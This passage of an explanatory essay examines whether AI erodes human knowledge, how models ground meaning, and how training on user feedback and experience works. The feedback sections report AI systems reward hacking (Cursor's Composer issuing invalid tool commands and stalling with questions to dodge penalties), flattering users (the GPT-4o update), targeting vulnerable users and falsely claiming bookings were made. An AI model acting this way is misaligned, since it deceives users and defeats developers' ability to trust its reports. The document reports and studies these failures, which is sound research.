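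Peterson gives an example of what AI may leave out. Two small language models, Phi-2 and Llama2-13b, each listed twenty languages 100 times. Their lists included Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and about 68 million speak Italian. Both models date from 2023. They would presumably have answered a direct question about sign languages. AI can make rare knowledge easier to find for people who know what to ask, but leave it out of the answers it gives to people who don't.

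### People who keep learning anyway

In the collapse theory, everyone in a generation is identical and learns only to improve their own decisions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that human societies don't work like this. In the societies anthropologists have studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and much of their work supports younger people. Senior doctors, teachers and engineers similarly train others and maintain standards. AI advice does not remove their reasons for doing this, so they would keep contributing even if beginners stopped.

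In the theory's equations, such people, like synthetic data, add a steady amount to general knowledge, which is enough to rule out a complete collapse. But senior doctors start as beginners, and if AI does the routine work that beginners learn from, there may be fewer experts a generation later. Robbins notes that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves cite research by Enrique Ide, who argues that automating entry-level jobs can stop experts from passing on what they know.

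Kallel and El Louadi mention reasons to learn other than efficiency, such as curiosity, professional pride, licensing rules and the risk of being sued. Surgeons, for example, must still train even if a chatbot answers well. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity of effort to be low in such professions and high where nobody checks how much people know, so general knowledge might erode in some fields and not in others.

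Another objection is that AI produces general knowledge itself, as it has in mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI may also help people share what they find. A doctor who lacks the time to write up an unusual case might do so if an AI drafted the report. Doctors could then add more to general knowledge even if they put in less effort overall.

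These objections make total collapse unlikely, but a partial decline remains possible in fields where AI discovers little and few people have a duty to keep learning. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people rely on it heavily. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if the advice keeps improving in those fields for long enough, the theory is wrong about them.

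### Does using AI reduce learning?

The theory also predicts that people will learn less when they have AI advice. Randomised trials of AI tutors, which are some of the best evidence on this, have shown gains ranging from small to large.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. Scores rose 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google was testing its own product, but another organisation designed and ran the exams.

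In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some practised mathematics on the website Khan Academy, which included an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as in studies of Khan Academy without AI. Students seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for keen students, but that most students did not use it as a tutor.

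*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) measured effort more directly than test scores do, in an experiment with 334 university students who were paid according to their exam results. Some had only a textbook. Others also had an AI tutor, which some of them could use only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor improved learning and did not lead students to read less, so it complemented their effort, at least when they knew they would have to take an exam.

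How students use the tutor probably explains part of the difference between these results. In Sierra Leone, teachers made sure students used the AI, and only about 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. But *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in two trials of a reading tutor, nearly half of the children left to use it on their own never did, so it could neither replace their effort nor add to it.

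These trials also test a different kind of AI from the one in the collapse theory, which does people's thinking for them. The tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee were meant to make students think. And students learn mathematics that others already know, so even a large change in their scores doesn't directly change general knowledge, though it matters later if it changes how many of them can do original work.

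The best evidence on professionals measures how well they work with AI. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarised by Kallel and El Louadi, customer-service agents with an AI assistant solved problems faster, and the least experienced gained most. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, professionals wrote faster and better with a chatbot. Neither result shows whether people knew more afterwards, because while the AI is available, someone who copies its good answers can perform as well as someone who learns from them.

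In a small laboratory study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who had written essays with a chatbot did worse after it was taken away than people who had never used one. Most of the chatbot users also could not quote from essays they had just produced. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was short and used an artificial task.

They propose comparing teams or companies that get AI assistants at different times and measuring how much each contributes to shared documentation and public code. Researchers would also need records of private discussions, because a programmer who stops posting publicly may still be explaining the same things to colleagues.

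## What would ground a model in the world, and does text already do it?

A model that learns from text depends on what other people have written for almost everything. People also rely on what others tell them most of the time, and philosophers have long asked when that is enough for knowledge.

### Knowing things on other people's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) starts by observing that each person believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Someone could gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them. Some evidence also takes training or talent to understand. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, doubted that he could ever follow the case for relativity.

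Hardwig concludes that a person can rationally believe a claim without evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Their reasons are about the other person's competence, so they don't add to the evidence for the claim. If a patient learns that a cardiologist has read the trials of a drug, the case for the drug doesn't get stronger, even if a million people repeat the cardiologist's opinion. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, however long the chain is.

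Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper about short-lived "charmed" particles that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then analysed it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that either a person can know such a result "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community knows it. If dependence on others ruled out knowledge altogether, most of science would not count as knowledge, so a model's dependence on human text is not by itself a reason to dismiss its answers.

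### When the speaker is a model

A listener can learn from testimony when someone had evidence for the claim, the claim reached the listener intact, and the listener had some reason to trust the source. A model's answers can fail each of these conditions.

A model's statement that smoking causes lung cancer traces back to researchers who compared smokers with non-smokers. But models also hallucinate, producing fluent false statements, sometimes ones that nobody has ever made. Such a statement doesn't trace back to anyone with evidence, and readers can't tell this from its wording. A link to a source helps because readers can then check whether anyone gathered evidence for the claim.

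A good track record is a reason to trust a model, but it is an average. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data. Suppose a model correctly answers 97% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, and nine in ten questions are common. Its overall accuracy is about 93%, which would mislead someone asking about a rare disease, where the model is right only 60% of the time.

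Hardwig notes that laypeople can check an expert by asking other experts or by looking for a motive to mislead. Both are harder with a model. A second model may have learned from the same pages, or from the first model's output, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a second human expert's. Checking for bias would mean looking into the developer and the training data, and most developers keep that data private.

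In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models lack the reflective knowledge needed to establish a truth in the first place. Reflective knowledge means grasping the reasons for a claim and being able to assess them. Hila accepts reliability as a standard for passing knowledge on, in line with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Commuters who cross a bridge rely on engineers to have followed a building standard, while an engineer can also examine the reasons for that standard and propose a change when new evidence comes in. In Hila's view, models reliably transmit conclusions that people have already justified, but they have neither the justification nor "access to ground truth", so their answers are only as good as their data.

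Hila supports this with philosophical argument, not experiments, but later events partly test it. The claim that models are only as good as their data is too strong. Chess models have outplayed everyone in their training data, and in 2026 models proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Hila's own example of reflective knowledge is following the steps of a proof, and a formal proof sets out every step. Hila could reply that such a result becomes knowledge only once people understand it. But proof checkers accepted the Riemann proof even though Alpöge released it before mastering all of it. Whether to call the result knowledge at that point is a choice about how to use the word, and doesn't affect what models can produce.

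Reflective knowledge, as Hila defines it, also includes awareness of how reliable one's own beliefs are. The evidence that models have this awareness is ambiguous, because the NVIDIA model that learned to abstain when uncertain may have improved partly by answering fewer questions.

Hila's argument is more convincing for facts that nobody can derive from existing text. Even for these facts, text sometimes supplies the reasons behind them. The report of a drug trial usually explains who took part and how the researchers measured harm, so a model can learn why a dose limit holds and point out that the trial included no children. But the report cannot give the model the result of a trial that nobody has run. So of the two things Hila finds missing, access to the facts matters more for future models than reflection does.

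### Symbols defined by other symbols

A different worry is that text might not connect a model to the world at all. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. A program can follow rules that link the symbol "cat" to "animal" and "fur", but those are only more symbols. Someone who knew no Chinese would have the same problem with a Chinese-only dictionary, because each definition would lead only to more Chinese words. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory images and to the features people use to sort things into categories.

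Language models turn tokens into vectors, or long lists of numbers, but the vectors capture how tokens relate to other tokens. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and its replies seem to mean something only because the castaways read meaning into them.

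Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked something like how to build a coconut catapult, but language models often answer such questions plausibly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; journal version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a version of the thought experiment in which the castaways never notice the switch. The only remaining dispute is then whether the messages mean anything.

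### Can a model's words refer to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they can. They focus on referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for. Harnad's sensory images do not provide this, because they are also representations, and something has to explain how they come to be about cats. For that explanation, Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to theories developed for animals, which set two conditions:

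1. An internal state carries information about something in the world, through some chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved that state because it carries the information.

Text can meet the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium, because what they have heard goes back to people who worked with it. A model trained on what people write is connected to uranium in the same way.

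The second condition gives a state its function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts' pumping explains why hearts exist today. When developers reward a model for factually accurate answers, training preserves the internal states that help produce them, so those states acquire the function of tracking facts. A state can have this function and still fail at it, as a heart can. An inaccurate model can therefore have meaningful states, just as a false statement is still about something.

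More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers found internal states that recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. When they flipped a piece on this internal board, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most text gives a much messier signal.

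On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but did not train the model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded. The robot's contact with objects therefore did not change the model's internal states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a model trained on recordings of everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime. It would have far more information about the world than a text model, but that information would still come from other people's encounters with things. They think the two models differ only in degree.

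Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the theory is based on animals whose survival depends on the things they represent. A frog that strikes at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, regardless of what anyone thinks. A language model succeeds if a human rater approves of its answer, so its connection to the world comes from the rater. Cojocariu concludes that models are not grounded, and that grounding comes from an organism's own experience of things before it has language.

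The observation about raters is more persuasive than the conclusion. People can talk about uranium with only a borrowed connection to it, so it is hard to see why such a connection would leave a model's words without meaning. Reward can also come from automatic tests, where a program that crashes earns nothing even if every rater would have approved of the code. But where raters do decide, training favours answers the raters believe to be true, which matters a great deal when they are wrong.

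*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, and they deny that this requires understanding or consciousness. Their argument answers the octopus story, at least for models rewarded for accuracy, but it gives little indication of whether the next model will have more knowledge.

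### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell and colleagues set aside the question of meaning and compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

These technologies also reorganise information and leave some of it out. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, so people can use it without understanding the whole economy. But prices may not reflect the harm from carbon emissions unless a government adds a tax. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

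Cultural technologies pass on what people learn by observing a changing world, acting on it and revising their beliefs. Farrell and colleagues argue that these technologies would be useless without such learning. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They accept that an artificial system could one day find things out for itself, but in 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from doing so. In the later essay *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

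The proofs of 2026 are innovations by any ordinary standard, so the view that people innovate and models transmit is now overstated. It is more accurate for observations. Nobody can deduce this year's unemployment rate from axioms, and a model that reports it is passing on statisticians' work, much as a newspaper does.

Models are also slower than markets to take in new information. Buyers and sellers change a price whenever they act on new information, while a model's parameters stay the same until a developer retrains it. Web search reduces this delay, but only for information that somebody has published.

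Farrell and colleagues agree on the main facts with Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also describe models as links in a chain of human communication. A library is a cultural technology too, and its books are about the world, but it has no way of detecting when one of them has become wrong.

### Meaning without correction

People in this debate often confuse two questions: whether a model's words are about the world, and whether feedback from the world can correct them when they are wrong. A model's words can be about the world even if the model gets no feedback that would correct them.

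Suppose a region has 1,000 wells. Inspectors tested them all five years ago, found the water safe and published the results. Since then, 50 wells have become contaminated, and nobody has noticed. A model trained on the published results answers that each well is safe. Its answers meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, because they derive from real water samples and the developer rewarded the model for accuracy. The answers are about those wells, but 50 of the answers are false.

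The training data will not reveal this. Raters who look up the published results will mark all 1,000 answers as correct. If a model gave the right answer for every well, the raters would mark only 950 as correct, and further training would push the model towards the 50 published errors. The raters' connection to the wells is good enough to give the model's words meaning, but it is five years out of date.

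Now suppose an inspector retests 100 wells chosen at random. On average, five turn out to be contaminated. Once the inspector publishes the results, a model can correct its answers about those five, but about 45 false answers remain. If all five contaminated wells lie downstream of an old mine, a model with a map could work out which others are probably contaminated too. Reasoning can extend a few observations to many untested cases, but it needs some observations to start from.

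Text can help correct an error without new measurements if the error conflicts with something else people have written. If one website misprints a test result, a model can find the mistake by comparing it with other sites. A report of a leak at the mine might also have warned a careful reader before anyone retested a well. But text doesn't help with an error that every source shares.

Correction is also possible without meaning. A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their argument pointed out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers to behave successfully. For example, the temperature of a room continually corrects a thermostat, but few people would say that the thermostat understands the word "cold".

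Continued improvement depends on this second kind of connection, through which the things a model describes can correct its answers. For the wells, an inspector's test result must reach the model and change its answer, even if a thousand older pages list the well as safe. The observation could also come from a villager who falls ill and tells the chatbot, or from an automatic sensor in the well.

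## Can users' reactions correct a model?

Most user reactions to a chatbot are less informative than a direct report that an answer was wrong. Users accept a suggestion, rephrase a question, say thank you or close the window. Some developers now train models directly on this behaviour, hoping it will show which answers were wrong.

### How behaviour becomes a reward

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, first tried this on its autocomplete model. The model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model then earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If p is the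 chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward stays silent otherwise. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction

average of R × ∇ log π(a)

where R is the reward, π(a) is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Rewarded actions become more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula requires reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can calculate the next one.

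The new autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

In 2026, Cursor applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

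1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters.
4. Automatic tests check whether the new version has become worse at anything important.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it, and the cycle starts again.

Cursor compared versions of its model by giving them to different groups of users. With the improved model, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are small, and Cursor published no margins of error.

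### What users' comments add

A comment can contain more information than a click. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study for Meta, examined a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail, in 26.5% of their messages, and expressed praise in only 1.25%. The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite its answers using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions.

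An OpenAI model compared the Llama models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before this training and 52% after it. But a model trained on rewrites made without the users' comments won 46.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from what users had said. Jin and colleagues also used a reward model to discard poor rewrites, and without this filter most of the gain disappeared.

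Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, make a stronger case for comments. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers. A large model fixed 86% of the errors on its own and 96% with feedback from a simulated user, while a small model went from 43% to 78%. Comments from real conversations raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

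These results partly follow from the design. The same model planted the error and wrote the feedback, so the simulated user always knew about the error. In the real conversations, a model is naturally more likely to fulfil a request that is in its input, and human graders agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring.

Developers need to filter users' feedback because many comments are unhelpful, but an AI filter may discard corrections of mistakes that models cannot detect by themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had resolved the issue. An AI judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

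### What approval is evidence of

Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time. Users approve every right answer and reject a wrong one with probability d. The share of approved answers that are right is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − d))

If users notice half of the errors (d = 0.5), about 82% of approved answers are right. If they notice a tenth (d = 0.1), 72% are right, which is barely better than for the model's answers overall. If they notice none, approval contains no information about accuracy, no matter how many users give it.

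People also reject some right answers, perhaps because they are unwelcome, so rejections are less reliable than they look. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong and users reject 5% of the right ones. If users notice and reject half of the wrong answers, 81% of the rejected answers are wrong. If they notice only a tenth, most of the rejected answers are right, and training on the rejections would push the model away from the truth more often than towards it.

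Whether users notice an error depends on what they can see. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar disease may have no way to tell that the answer is wrong. People can also stop looking. In Cursor data reported by The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of developers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. If developers who check notice half of the errors and the others notice none, this change would lower d, the share of errors noticed, from 0.45 to 0.3. In the example, the share of approved answers that are right would fall from 81% to 77%. Some of these developers probably rely on automatic tests, which would reduce the loss.

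Better models make this problem less urgent but harder to solve. In Le's theory, people check a model's output less as errors become rarer, so their reactions contain less information about the errors that remain.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when users cannot see the outcome. Small models handled simulated customers by day and trained each night on the conversations that seemed to have gone well. In a customer-service test, the agent changed bookings and orders in a database that customers could not see. A separate model judged each conversation by the customer's final reaction. It classified the reactions correctly, but customers often thanked the agent for work it had not done, and 80% of the selected conversations were failures.

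After 30 days, the larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. When Kongsilp trained it only on conversations that had truly succeeded, it rose from 28% to 35%. It still became worse at other tasks, so learning from failed conversations was not the only problem.

In a simulated online shop, customers knew whether they had received the right product. An early version of the judging model counted customers' thanks for trying as a sign of success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. Kongsilp does not know why, but clear verdicts were rare and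 gave the model only about two lessons a day.

The experiments used tiny models and simulated users, and in the shop the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. The customer-service result should still apply more widely, because even a model that interpreted reactions perfectly could not learn from them something the customer did not know.

### Approval and consequences

Approval records what a user thought of an answer, often within seconds of receiving it. The consequences of acting on the answer can reveal errors that the user missed. For example, a traveller might thank an agent for a booking and then find at the airport that it does not exist.

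Software makes some consequences easy to record. Cursor measures a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that is still in the project after fixed periods. This is a stricter standard than acceptance. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 contributions written with Claude Code, but points out that acceptance doesn't show whether quality lasts.

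Code that programmers keep may still be wrong. A security flaw can remain for years because nobody has found it, and more bad code will survive if programmers stop reading what the agent writes. They may also delete good code because their plans have changed. It is better evidence of good code if the program still runs a month later, passes tests written since then and has caused no bug reports, because whether a program crashes does not depend on the programmer's opinion of the code.

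In other fields, the developer rarely learns of the consequences. If a patient takes too much acetaminophen on a chatbot's advice, a hospital may record the liver damage weeks later, but the chatbot's record of the conversation may end with the patient thanking it.

### Flattery and manipulation

Training on approval can also teach a model to please people without giving better answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users give to about one message in a thousand. Their reward model predicted very accurately which versions of the chatbot would receive more hearts but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

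The version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot began to say goodbye too early. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by about 4%.

The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

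The update did well on standard tests, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

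Earlier research had shown that this could get much worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one test, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and others did not. The model could therefore earn the most approval by encouraging only the first group. It learned to do so even when that group made up only 2% of users, and it behaved normally with the rest.

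In another test, the booking software failed, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped making this false claim but learned to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed these changes, probably because they did not simulate the kind of users the model had learned to target.

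*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might weaken their control over their own beliefs or decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this received more thumbs-up ratings than average. So some real users, like the simulated ones, reward answers that may harm them, but this does not show that a deployed model has learned to seek out such users.

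Meta has become more cautious about training on these signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found predictions of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up when the conversation is ending and the model is being polite. They now use these predictions only to help choose among candidate answers for training, and paid annotators provide the main reward. They aimed to make people chat more, so we can learn little about accuracy even from their successes.

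### Do real users expose tricks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. In a simulated test, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work, so they complain when a trick gets in the way, and their complaints alert developers to the problem.

When training its agent Composer, Cursor originally discarded any interaction in which the agent had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

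Composer's second trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which it learned because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The company noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Like Composer's original reward, Meta's did not measure whether a question was worth asking, but it had the opposite effect. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, so Meta's prediction model scored long answers above them.

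Cursor's argument holds when users can see the harm a trick does, such as an unfinished task. But users' displeasure did not correct Composer automatically in either case. Engineers had to notice what the reward left out and change the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that improving the reward improves the model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and in these cases it did not.

The argument is weakest for tricks that users enjoy. Flattery raised approval in OpenAI's early test, and a customer is happy with a false booking confirmation until they try to travel. Releasing the GPT-4o update widely helped expose its flattery within days, because OpenAI was monitoring users' feedback along with its own signals, but the update had already reached the public by then.

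### Privacy, delay and unrepresentative users

Developers can't use everything that users reveal. Han and colleagues worked with conversations stripped of identifying details, and Nie and colleagues filter out such details before annotation and training. This protects users but can also remove the useful part of a report. If a filter deletes the village's name from a message about bad water, the developer won't know which well to test. In Kongsilp's approach, a model learns on the user's device, which keeps the data private but limits the model's size.

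Frequent updates also make slow feedback harder to use. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but a bug might not appear until a month later. If Cursor released an update every five hours, that bug would come from a version about 144 updates old, and the training formula works properly only with reactions to the current version. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

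The people who react are not typical either. Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and training on them increased such reactions most in emotional conversations such as role-play. Drawing on more people helped in a study by Jin and colleagues, where a model trained on data from 1,268 users did better than one trained on the same amount of data from ten.

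But, as with voting, a larger crowd can outweigh the one person who knows something. If a thousand villagers thank the chatbot for saying their well is safe and one reports falling ill, that report helps only if someone treats it as a reason to test the water.

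## Can experiments and action replace human-written knowledge?

An AI agent that controlled testing equipment could check the well itself, without waiting for a villager to fall ill. Some researchers expect future models to learn mostly from such actions and their results, and much less from human writing.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained only to imitate people can become competent at what people already do, but probably can't go far beyond it. In their view, existing text doesn't contain new theorems or technologies, and developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the text that could improve a strong model. Human ratings impose a similar limit. If an expert judges proposed experiments before anyone runs them, training favours those the expert expects to work, and the model can't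 discover one that the expert underrates.

Training data should improve as the agent does, according to David Silver, who led the development of several game-playing programs at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. A fixed recipe for synthetic data keeps producing the same kind of exercise however good the model gets, but an agent that learns to run harder experiments gets results it could not have obtained before. One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

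Silver and Sutton expect such agents to differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They learn continuously over months or years, not in separate conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and diet for a year and adjust its advice.
- They act and observe directly, for example by running code, operating a telescope or moving a robot arm.
- Their rewards come from consequences. An expert's opinion of a cake recipe is a prediction, but someone who has eaten the cake can report how it tasted.
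- They plan by predicting what their actions will do. They learn these predictions from experience and correct them when something else happens.

People can still supply the rewards, as the person eating the cake does. But they now report something they observed, so their reports are fresh human data.

Silver and Sutton add that text passes on its writers' mistakes. A model trained on the writing of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by referring to spirits, and one trained on the writing of 300 years ago would use Newton's laws. People replaced these ideas by testing them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support part of this argument, since practice with automatic checks enabled models to prove results that people had not, although those models had first learned from human text.

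### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Two DeepMind programs show what a system can achieve with and without human examples. AlphaGo first learned to imitate people's games of Go, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero used no human games. It began with random moves and learned as follows:

1. For each position, a neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
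3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner.

For each position, training reduces the error

(z − v)² − Σ_i π_i log p_i

Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast of it. π_i is the share of the search spent on move i, and p_i is the probability the network gave that move. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games to learn from. The opponent is always exactly as strong as the player, so the games never become too easy.

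AlphaGo and AlphaZero both played better than any human. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was the stronger of the two, so those games turned out to be unnecessary. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaGo also surpassed the people it had imitated. Learning from human examples did not limit it to human level, because it kept practising afterwards.

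Two features of Go made this possible. First, its rules never change, and DeepMind had built them into AlphaZero, so the program could calculate the exact position after each move and play millions of games using only computing power. A later program, MuZero, learned to predict the effects of moves for itself, but it still practised on games with fixed rules. Second, every game of Go has an indisputable winner. A company that tries a new strategy has neither advantage, because it can't replay the year with a different decision, and its managers may disagree about whether the strategy worked.

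Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the methods that mastered games did not carry over to open-ended problems, but they expect agents that combine the broad abilities of language models with real-world feedback to close this gap. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is less sure. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he calls Go "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", and it is difficult to see what would play Go's role in a messier world.

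### Synthetic data, simulations and other minds

Models could also practise in simulations or on synthetic data, but Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" in an August 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He appeared with a former student, Khurram Javed. The two have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

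Sutton's main objection is that the world is vastly more complex than any program, partly because it contains so many other minds. A simulated robot leaves out much of the friction and wear in a real robot's motors. Synthetic data also can't reveal what a particular person is thinking. Sutton gave the example of the investors conducting the interview, whose thoughts mattered to someone running a new company.

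Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. Suppose a company wants a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could produce good examples, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

An interviewer objected that some developers train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to compare the simulation with real driving and correct it, probably many times. Javed would like agents to build their own simulators and correct them from experience. By this account, simulation works well when it is regularly corrected, so Javed's criticism applies mainly to simulations that nobody compares with the world.

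Sutton's point about other minds also implies a limit on learning from experience. An agent that talks to an investor observes what the investor says and does, but not what the investor thinks. People's letters, diaries and forum posts are often better evidence of their thoughts than anything an agent could observe in a short meeting.

The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...* (2026) replies that the objections are weakest in mathematics and programming, where synthetic answers can be checked. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens. This is consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which synthetic data helped most when it started from human text or passed a good test.

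### Human text as a starting point

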